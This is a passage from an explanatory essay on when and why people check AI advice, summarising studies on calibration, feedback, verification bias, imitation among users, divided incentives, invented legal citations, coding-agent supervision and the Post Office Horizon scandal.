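The researchers then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. People would still be assigned 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw the new model's estimates and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the model's own. These projections assume that people would respond to a given estimate from the new model as participants responded to GPT-4o's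 in 2024.

The cut-offs of 33% and 69% also depend on the task. The researchers counted every wrong verdict equally, but a hospital would want a person to look at many more of the cases where a mistake could kill someone.

### Knowing how reliable the advice is

In all of this work, people have the unusual advantage of knowing how reliable the advice is. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the decision-maker knows how likely the AI is to give each answer in each state. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. The researchers calibrated the estimates by adjusting the AI's raw scores against known answers, and they explained the calibration to participants and tested their understanding.

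Boyacı and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the user only partly trusts the machine, but they calculate accuracy from her own beliefs, so the proof does not cover a user whose beliefs are wrong. Suppose the clinician whose machine clears 70% of patients wrongly believes that everyone it clears is healthy. If 5% of them are ill, she misses those cases, but she would have missed them even if she had known the true rate, because examining a patient is not worth the effort in this example until the chance of illness reaches about 12%. Above that level, her mistaken belief leads her to make more errors than she would with no machine. Only 15% of all patients have the disease, so a machine that bad would be almost useless, but she could go on trusting it because she never examines the patients it clears.

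The entropy formula is also a simplification because it depends only on probabilities. It treats discovering that a legal case does not exist and discovering that a real case does not support the argument as equally difficult if they are equally likely beforehand, although the second usually takes a lawyer much longer. The models also assume that people can get exactly as much information as they want, while many real tests and searches must be done in full or not at all. The figures in the treatment example are therefore not a forecast for any hospital. A hospital could find out whether it has the same problem by recording which tests its clinicians order before and after it introduces a tool, as well as whether their final decisions are right.

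## How experience and other users change checking

A user who stops checking also stops learning about her tool. The bookkeeper whose new tool is either 99% or 90% reliable could reasonably relax her checking after 30 checks that find no errors. But a 90% tool would pass all 30 about 8% of the time. If she then accepts everything, she loses an average of $20 an entry instead of $14, and she can't tell from the accepted entries, which look the same as before.

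She can protect herself fairly cheaply by still checking one entry in 20, chosen at random. This costs her about 42 cents an entry with the better tool. With the worse one, she finds an error after about 250 entries on average and can then go back to checking closely.

A user discovers some errors without checking, for example when a client complains, but often too late to learn much from them. The tool may have changed by then. In other kinds of work, a bad outcome may depend on so many things that she can't tell whether the tool's advice caused it.

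### Advice without feedback

People may not notice when an adviser is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

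| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

In one experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In a separate experiment, students did not get this feedback, and the chatbot's record made no difference. The experiments had 123 and 128 students. The fifth question was one the student had been unsure about.

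A third experiment randomly assigned which students got feedback. The final question was the one each student had most confidently answered correctly. Among students who talked with the chatbot and got feedback, 67% gave up their right answer if the chatbot had always been right, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

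In the second experiment, students without feedback did not grow more trusting as unchecked answers accumulated. They were easy to persuade from the start and stayed that way. They showed some discernment, since in the first conversation the chatbot persuaded people more often when it argued for the truth (84% against 57%, across the first two experiments). But these impressions did not lead them to trust the chatbot less in later conversations. Because the researchers had told them not to look anything up, the results show how people learn when they can't check but don't show how often people would choose to check.

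A person without feedback can still compare a tool's answers with her own. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) gives a formula for how often two independent judges agree on a yes-or-no question. If one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate tool on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate tool on 56%, so she can use agreement to judge how accurate a tool is. If she is right only half the time, she will agree with both tools on 50% of questions. The students in the first two experiments had scored 49% on their own, so agreement could not have helped them judge the tool.

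Feedback does not always change how reliable people think an AI is. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases.

Someone who leaves her estimate unchanged after seeing the AI succeed need not be stubborn. Suppose she thinks the AI is 80% reliable and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed cases. By the benchmark that Biswas and colleagues use, she should raise her estimate to only 82% after a success, which she might well round back to 80%. After a failure, she should lower it to 73%. People did change their estimates more often when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

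### A doctor who may never find out

Someone who regularly sees whether a tool was right can still misjudge it if she sees the outcome in only some cases. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows this with a mathematical model of a doctor who supervises a machine. For each patient, the machine recommends for or against a biopsy. The doctor combines this recommendation with her own judgment and orders the biopsy if the risk of disease is high enough. The biopsy shows whether the machine was right. Without a biopsy, she does not find out and does not change her opinion of the machine, a problem de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias.

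Suppose the doctor correctly classifies 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, and knows that the machine is right for either 90% or 70% of each group. She orders a biopsy when a patient's risk is above average. She should follow the machine if she thinks it is probably more accurate than she is, and her own judgment otherwise. The table shows 1,000 patients for whom she follows the machine.

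| | Better machine, 20% of patients ill | Worse machine, 80% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, biopsy recommended (she sees a success) | 180 | 560 |
| Healthy, biopsy recommended (she sees an error) | 80 | 60 |
| Healthy, no biopsy (an unseen success) | 720 | 140 |
| Ill, no biopsy (an unseen error) | 20 | 240 |

With these accuracies, one error is stronger evidence than four successes. The better machine is right nine times for every error, but the doctor sees only 180 successes against 80 errors and concludes that she probably has the worse one. She goes back to her own judgment and orders biopsies for patients the machine would have cleared. She then finds that the machine is right about 90% of the time and starts to follow it again, and this cycle repeats forever.

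With the worse machine, she sees more than nine successes for every error, and can become more and more confident in it even though it misses 240 of 800 ill patients. Whether this happens depends partly on luck, because if a run of early errors sends her back to her own judgment, she may learn the truth and stay with it. In this example, she never settles on the better machine if fewer than about 33% of patients are ill, and she can settle on the worse one if more than about 65% are.

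In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, de Véricourt says that mistrust of algorithms may not be the only reason a doctor overrules a good machine. However, mistrust can make the problem worse. If the doctor gives the machine's errors too much weight, she may permanently reject a machine that makes better decisions than she does.

The doctor falls into this trap partly because she ignores indirect evidence, not only because verification is costly. When 20% of patients are ill, the better machine recommends 260 biopsies per 1,000 patients and the worse one 380, so she could tell them apart by counting recommendations. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who makes full use of the cases she does not verify will eventually learn which machine she has. But she would have to know how many of her patients are ill, and few people keep such counts.

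The bookkeeper would be in the same position if her tool flagged doubtful expenses and she opened only those. She would learn how often it raises a false alarm, but not what it misses, unless she also opened some of the entries it had not flagged.

### When colleagues stop checking

A user can also learn from other people. If her colleagues accept a tool's answers unchecked, they may have tested it and found it reliable. But they may just be copying one another, in which case ten colleagues who don't check provide little more evidence that the tool is reliable than one does.

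Another researcher named Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated how such habits might spread. No people took part. Biswas wrote rules for 400 simulated users and ran them through 100 rounds of tasks. On each task, a user solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer or verifies it. A correct answer is worth 1, a partly correct one ½ and a wrong one 0. If she believes that the AI's answer is correct with probability C, partly correct with probability H and wrong with probability W, the three actions are worth

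Solve alone: q − (cost of solving)

Accept: C + ½H − (cost of using the AI)

Verify: C + ½H(1 + m) + W × e × q − (cost of using the AI) − (cost of verifying)

Here q is her chance of solving the task herself, m is the chance that verifying turns a partly correct answer into a correct one, and e is the chance that it exposes a wrong answer, which she then replaces with her own. Verifying is therefore better than accepting when ½Hm + Weq is greater than the cost of verifying. This is the bookkeeper's rule, adjusted for partly correct answers and for the chance that her own answer is wrong.

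Users choose better actions more often than worse ones, but they do not always choose the best. Suppose a user estimates the three probabilities at 70%, 10% and 20%, with m = 0.5, e = 0.8 and q = 0.6. Verifying gains her 0.121 but costs 0.15 on a fairly hard task, so she verifies about three times for every four times she accepts.

In Biswas's model, a user updates her beliefs about the AI after each task. If she checked the answer, she learns how good it was. If she accepted it unchecked, she learns less and sometimes overestimates its quality. Trust can therefore grow without good evidence, but only because Biswas assumed it would. The students in the chatbot experiments showed no such growth.

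Biswas represents imitation by adding a bonus to accepting. The bonus is the share of a user's neighbours who accepted unchecked in the last round, multiplied by a strength s. The user in the example verifies once for every 27 times she accepts if s is 0.3 and all her neighbours accept.

With a poor AI and hard tasks, overreliance averaged about 0.30 when users could not see one another's behaviour and about 0.51 when they could. This measure counts accepting a wrong answer unchecked as 1 and a partly correct one as ½. Seeing others' behaviour also reduced the share of tasks on which users verified from 29% to 0.4%. When users shared only their experiences of the AI, their opinions converged but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. Some rise was inevitable once Biswas had made accepting more attractive, so the size of the effect is more interesting than its direction, but that size depends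 on a value of s that nobody has measured.

Biswas also asks whether a group can tip suddenly from checking to not checking. In a simplified version with two choices, the share of users who accept unchecked, u, settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

where c is the advantage of being careful and θ is how consistently people choose the better option. For the group to have two stable states, the right-hand side must somewhere rise faster than u itself. Its greatest slope is θs/4, so θs has to exceed 4.

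That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because c must also fall within a certain range. When θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6 and the range is roughly 0.26 to 0.34. At c = 0.30, the same group could settle with about 7% or about 93% accepting unchecked, depending on where it started. At c = 0.20 nearly everyone ends up accepting unchecked, and at c = 0.40 nearly everyone is careful.

The full simulation never showed two stable states, even with θ at 30. Groups ended up in the same state whether they began with high or low trust. Biswas attributes this to differences between users and to changes in c as they learn. Checking declined smoothly as s rose, which might be harder for an organisation to notice than a sudden collapse but should also be easier to reverse.

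Biswas then tried three remedies, with s at 0.3:

| Change | Tasks on which users verify | Average loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Cut the cost of verifying by three-quarters | 12% | 0.24 |
| Weaken the pull of unchecked use by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Let users see when others verify | 100% | 0.07 |

The comparison favours the last remedy because Biswas gave visible verification a pull of 1.0, more than three times the pull of unchecked use. A weaker pull brought only a partial recovery. Cutting the cost of verifying saved about 0.11 on a fairly hard task, too little to offset a bonus of nearly 0.3. The table therefore does not show that lowering this cost matters less in general. When Biswas varied the model's settings with a poor AI and hard tasks, the cost of verifying affected overreliance most.

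There is some evidence that norms affect real people's use of algorithms. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) discusses work by Bogard and Shu (2022), who found that a social norm favouring an algorithm could reverse people's reluctance to use it. This does not show whether people also copy one another's checking. A company could test that by showing some teams, but not others, how often their colleagues check.

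### Experienced users of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

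The rise in automatic approval could mean that users are increasingly neglecting to check. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. But a user who doesn't intervene may have watched the turn closely and found nothing to correct.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

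Interruptions might also rise without any increase in supervision. Users who have turned off approval have to interrupt to stop a bad action, which they could otherwise refuse when asked to approve it. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because users would then have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others, assuming that all sessions had the same number of turns and only the mix of sessions changed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

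The records do not necessarily show that individuals changed, either. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the report came out in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusual from the start, and people who were disappointed with the agent may have stopped using it. The same doubt applies to F-Secure's finding that daily chatbot users accept answers more readily than weekly users.

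The cost explanation predicts that people will approve fewer steps individually as they gather evidence that a tool is reliable. Programmers can easily gather this evidence by running the code, although they may miss subtle bugs. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that the extra trust was at least partly deserved, but Claude, not a person, judged which tasks had succeeded. In law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, Anthropic expects people to hand over control more slowly or differently.

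People were less often involved in complex work than in simple work. Among actions taken by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more work, and only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible. Customers may therefore have had good reason to let most actions proceed without approval.

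Neither automatic approvals nor interruptions show how many errors users missed. If new and experienced users supervised the same tasks with the same planted errors, we could see whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments or only more often.

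## When the person who checks does not bear the loss

The bookkeeper runs her own practice, so she bears both the effort of checking and the loss from any error she misses. Many people who use automated tools at work bear only part of the loss from an error, and the rest falls on an employer, a client or a stranger. They may then skip checks that would be worthwhile overall, even if they know exactly how reliable the tool is and correctly weigh their own effort against their own losses.

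Suppose the bookkeeper hires an assistant, pays him by the entry and gives him the tool that is right 90% of the time. A wrong entry still costs $200, but he bears only $50 and she bears the rest. Checking an entry costs him $10 in time and catches 80% of errors. Each check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $50 = $4 to him, so he skips it, although it is worth $16 to the two of them combined. Over 1,000 entries, never checking leaves him $6,000 better off and her $12,000 worse off.

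He would check if he bore more than $125 of each loss, or if a check took less than $4 of his time. She could also pay him for each check, since he would accept anything over $6 and a check is worth $12 to her. But she would need to know that he had checked. A check of this tool finds no error 92% of the time, and an entry he checked and found correct looks the same as one he never opened.

Badly divided incentives can also lead to too much checking. With the 95% tool, a check is worth only $8 to the assistant and his employer together. If the assistant expects to lose a $300 bonus for every error, a check is worth $12 to him, so he checks and wastes $2 an entry. An assistant paid by the hour might also check too much, because his employer pays for the time.

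### A worker and an institution

In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model a worker who also decides whether to use the tool at all. She hands a share x of her tasks to an AI tool and does the rest by hand. She is right with probability w, and the AI is right with probability a. Checking an AI answer costs her v and exposes an error with probability f. Both rise with the effort she puts in. Doing a task by hand, or redoing it after finding an error, costs her C. If the AI costs nothing to run, her chance of success and average cost per task are

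Success = (1 − x)w + x[a + (1 − a)fw]

Cost = (1 − x)C + x[v + (1 − a)fC]

She gains b from a success and loses m from a failure. The institution gains B and loses M, and it counts only a fraction k of her effort as a cost to itself:

Worker's utility = b × success − m × (1 − success) − cost

Institution's utility = B × success − M × (1 − success) − k × cost

The worker chooses x and her checking effort to suit herself. The institution sees the results but does not control how she gets them.

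In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker (b = 8, m = 6) and 26 to the institution (B = 14, M = 12). Delegating a task unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 1.4. If she is a poor checker, she will delegate any task that would take her more than 1.4 units of effort by hand. The institution's expected payoff falls by 2.6, and it gains only 0.3 (k) of each unit of effort she saves. Unchecked delegation would benefit the institution only if a task took her more than 8.7 units of effort by hand, and no task in this example takes more than 5.

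The worker always ends up in one of three regimes: manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation. The table shows a few imagined workers under the paper's settings. Even with maximum effort, the poor checkers would catch only one AI error in six, while the good checker catches 59% with the effort she chooses.

| Worker | AI's accuracy | Her best choice | Tasks done right | Value to institution without AI | Value with AI |
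|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast by hand (C = 1), poor checker | 65% | Manual work | 75% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Slow by hand (C = 2), poor checker | 65% | Unchecked delegation | 65% | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Slow by hand (C = 2), good checker | 65% | Checked delegation | 80% | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Fast by hand (C = 1), poor checker | 70% | Unchecked delegation | 70% | 7.2 | 6.2 |

The last row shows how a better tool can make a worker's output worse. When the AI was right 65% of the time, the fast worker did better by hand. At 70%, she loses only 0.7 from lower accuracy by delegating and saves 1 in effort, so she delegates everything. She is better off, but the institution gets less than it did before she had AI. Her output is worse than her manual work whenever the AI's accuracy is between about 68% and 74%.

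Behaviour jumps between regimes because, for any given level of checking, the worker's utility changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates. Delegating half her tasks gives her the average of the utilities from delegating none and delegating all, so one of the extremes is always at least as good. If a poor checker's manual cost rises from just under 1.4 to just over it, she switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything, and her value to the institution drops from about 7.1 to 4.9.

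Quality can fall slightly even when a worker gets better at checking. A fast worker (C = 1) starts to delegate once she is good enough at checking to catch about 35% of the AI's errors. The institution's value then falls from 7.2 to 7.0, because she is right 74% of the time instead of 75%. If her checking improves further, the institution is better off than it was before she delegated.

The researchers suggest that these jumps may explain why failures of accountability can appear suddenly. But they also show that the change becomes gradual if delegation becomes more burdensome as a worker does more of it. An office of people with different abilities might also change gradually, since they would not all switch at once.

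In the basic model, delegation can reduce a worker's value to the institution only if the AI is less accurate than she is. As AI tools become more accurate than workers on more tasks, this harm should become less common. But workers could still skip checks that would have further improved the institution's results.

Better incentives may be expensive. To get the slow, poor checker to work by hand again, the institution would have to pay her an extra 6 for every success. Because it would pay this reward on every task she gets right, it would be left with a value of 2.4, less than the 4.9 it gets when she delegates without checking. A penalty of 6 for every failure would also get her to work by hand, but it would leave her worse off than before the AI arrived, and she might quit.

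If the institution can observe checking, it could reward that instead. But paying the poor checker just enough to check with maximum effort raises her value to the institution only from 4.9 to about 5.2, because she still misses five out of six errors. In the paper's examples, a worker can often reach the institution's standard most easily by getting better at detecting errors.

To show how an institution might apply the model to its own records, the researchers used data on radiology cases that clinicians had read with and without AI. They picked one clinician and 38 cases, counting a case as a success only if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases alone and 15 with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone succeeded in 14. The researchers inferred from these figures that the clinician's checks caught 9.3% of the AI's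 errors, and the model implied that the clinician should work without AI.

The 9.3% figure depends on a single case, since one more success with AI would have doubled it and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. The researchers also inferred how much the clinician valued a correct diagnosis by assuming that the clinician had chosen the best level of checking, so the exercise cannot test whether clinicians choose that level. They present the exercise as an illustration.

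### Paying people to think for themselves

If people skip effort because others get most of the benefit, paying them for the effort should change what they do. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this with people who could either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. In their model, a person who would be right with probability h on her own accepts an AI that is right with probability a when

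a ≥ h − (cost of effort) / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a user earns 6 pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer herself. If she would be right 80% of the time alone, she will accept any AI that is right more than about 63% of the time. That is sensible for her but bad for anyone who needs the right answer. Paying her a bonus of 1.25 pence (the 1 penny divided by her 80% chance of being right) for each right answer she works out herself would raise her threshold for accepting the AI to 80%.

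The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph came with an AI's suggestion and a rough indication of its confidence. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the item themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus if they had solved the item themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

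| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions accepted without trying to solve the item | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people are better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI is better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, as the cost explanation predicts. Their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Overall accuracy differed by only about a point, or a tenth of a standard deviation, which with 60 people in each group would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Holstein and colleagues report the difference as highly significant, but their weighted test appears to treat the sample as far larger than it was. The gain of about seven points on items where people are better than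 the AI is more promising, but the same doubt applies.

The flat bonus also paid people who only pretended to solve an item, because they had already seen the AI's suggestion and could enter the same answer. Matching answers made up 45.4% with the flat bonus and 17.3% without one. Some of these people may have reached the AI's answer on their own, but others admitted copying it for the bonus. This copying may also be why people accepted fewer suggestions where the AI was better but did not become less accurate there.

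An employer who pays for independent judgment could have the same trouble. The targeted bonus limited it by paying only where a person was likely to add something, but this works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people finished fewer items.

### Telling people they are responsible

It would be easier to remind people that the decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find the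 errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

For the first job, the group warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of the most detailed information on applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly. The group told of their responsibility said they felt more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the control group on any measure.

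Neither message led to better choices. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The people warned about errors still rated their decisions more highly than the control group did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). Participants who checked more chose better applicants, but they may have been more able or more interested in the task.

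The experiment is weak evidence of what happens when people bear the loss, because nobody in it lost anything by choosing badly. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight simulator studies in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. They also mention research in which making people responsible for how they decided improved their performance, but making them responsible for the outcome did not. If that also holds in hiring, an employer might do better to ask recruiters how they checked the ratings than to punish them for bad hires.

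### Lawyers, courts and invented citations

Courts have tried to make lawyers bear more of the loss from invented citations. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third.

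He had logged only 117 cases in the fourth quarter by then. At that pace the quarter would end with about 200, although some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. He largely attributes the decline to better AI models, and he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. The database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI tools also cite real cases for points those cases do not support and rely on decisions that other courts have set aside. These errors look like ordinary legal writing, so they are less likely to reach the database.

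When a lawyer files a false citation, her client may lose the case, and the court and the other side waste time looking for the cited source. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because the sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation they risk by not checking outweigh the effort of doing so. But more than 800 of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve lawyers, so these penalties do not ensure that every lawyer checks.

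A penalty affects a lawyer's decision to check only to the extent that she expects to be caught. A New York appeals court imposed a $10,500 penalty on a lawyer and his firm. Suppose a lawyer faces the same penalty, her time is worth $300 an hour, and one citation in 100 is invented. Looking up a case takes her five minutes, which costs $25. If the court would notice an invented case half the time, each lookup saves her an average of $52.50 in sanctions, so it is worth more than it costs.

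Suppose that one citation in 100 is to a real case that does not support the argument. Reading each case closely enough to find out might take her half an hour, costing $150. If the court would notice such an error one time in ten, reading a case saves her only $10.50 on average. Sanctions of this size give her a good reason to confirm that a case exists, but little reason to read it. On the same figures, skipping even the lookup makes sense only if fewer than about one citation in 200 is invented. Lawyers who skip it may believe that invented citations are that rare, expect nobody to notice, or not be weighing the risk.

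Most of the cases in the database, as Hicks notes, involve people representing themselves, who have the most to lose if their case fails. Divided incentives therefore do not easily explain why they didn't check. Information costs are probably a better explanation, because these people may not know that chatbots invent cases and may find it hard to judge a legal authority even after finding it.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

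AI tools may save lawyers little if they check everything. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the value of AI to a lawyer is the time and money it saves minus what the lawyer spends verifying its output. Because lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, he expects that the more efficient AI makes their work, the more they will need to check by hand, often leaving a negligible net gain. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a research task that would take ten hours by hand. If the AI's answer contains 25 citations, confirming that each case exists and supports the argument could take eight hours or more.

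The result depends heavily on how long each check takes. Eight hours for 25 citations is about 19 minutes each. At five minutes each, checking would take about two hours, and the lawyer would save most of the ten hours. Some of the checking also replaces work she would have done anyway, because she would have had to read the important cases if she had done the research by hand. Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). In a reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that the argument does not rest on fresh empirical evidence.

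The argument is strongest when a lawyer has no way to decide what to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) discusses an American ethics opinion that lets lawyers verify less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. A lawyer who cannot run such a test has to verify everything or accept a significant risk. The bookkeeper has the same problem with unusual entries, but the lawyer's professional duties may not let her accept the errors that the checking rule would allow.

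Even if each lawyer checks sensibly, others may have more checking to do. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) argues that cheaper drafting will probably lead to more filings, so total checking could rise even if a smaller share of citations is false. Much of that work falls on law clerks, judges and opposing lawyers, who did not choose the tool and save nothing from it.

### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

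In the Horizon scandal, the UK Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran its branches pay for errors in accounting software that it could have checked and they could not. It introduced the software, called Horizon, from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. According to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them because of faults in the software.

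English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon therefore had to find some evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of the technical records.

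Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once put the burden on anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the requirement missed the main causes of error, because most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from wrong data people had entered. It also thought computers were becoming too complex to examine and certify in full. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

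The Commission's reasoning resembles the checking rule, because it held that proof was expensive and would catch few errors that mattered. That reasoning did not hold for Horizon's errors. A sub-postmaster could see that money was missing from the accounts, but she could not tell whether a software fault, a mistake at the counter or a theft had caused it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption has always rested on incorrect conclusions by the Commission.

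The time and money that checking takes explain only part of what went wrong. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and had failed to disclose them properly. Quicker and cheaper checks would not be enough when an organisation hides what it knows, so it also needs a duty to disclose.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. Its web page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, after the government that launched it left office in 2026, which suggests that the ministry had not published a formal response by then.

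Bringing back the old rule might not be enough either. PROBabLE Futures, a group of academics who study the use of AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption that followed it are outdated, because police and courts increasingly use probabilistic systems. A face recognition system can work as intended and still pick out the wrong person. To judge its evidence, a court would need to know how often that happens, as well as whether the computer was working properly.

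## Failures to check that cost does not explain

A person can miss an error without being careless. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, pointed out that nobody can watch everything at once, so even an ideal operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if she looks less often than an optimal monitor would. The bookkeeper who checks one entry in 20 from her 99% tool misses 96% of its errors, but this does not show that she is complacent.

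*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this standard to a flight simulation in which people did several tasks at once, one of them automated. The model puts a cost on each way of dividing attention. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, which looks like complacency. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

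A missed error is evidence against the cost explanation only if the person skipped a check that was worth making given what she knew, or ignored information she already had.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant attempted seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants had access to a chatbot and could choose whether to consult it. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise.

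In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning.

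Participants had good reason to think that the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, was better at puzzles than they were, even though checking its answer could take only seconds. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Still, someone who expects to be right 46% of the time alone, and expects the chatbot to be right 90% of the time, does well to follow it. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, slightly more than people without it.

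The 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. A participant who had already thought of 10 cents would have taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

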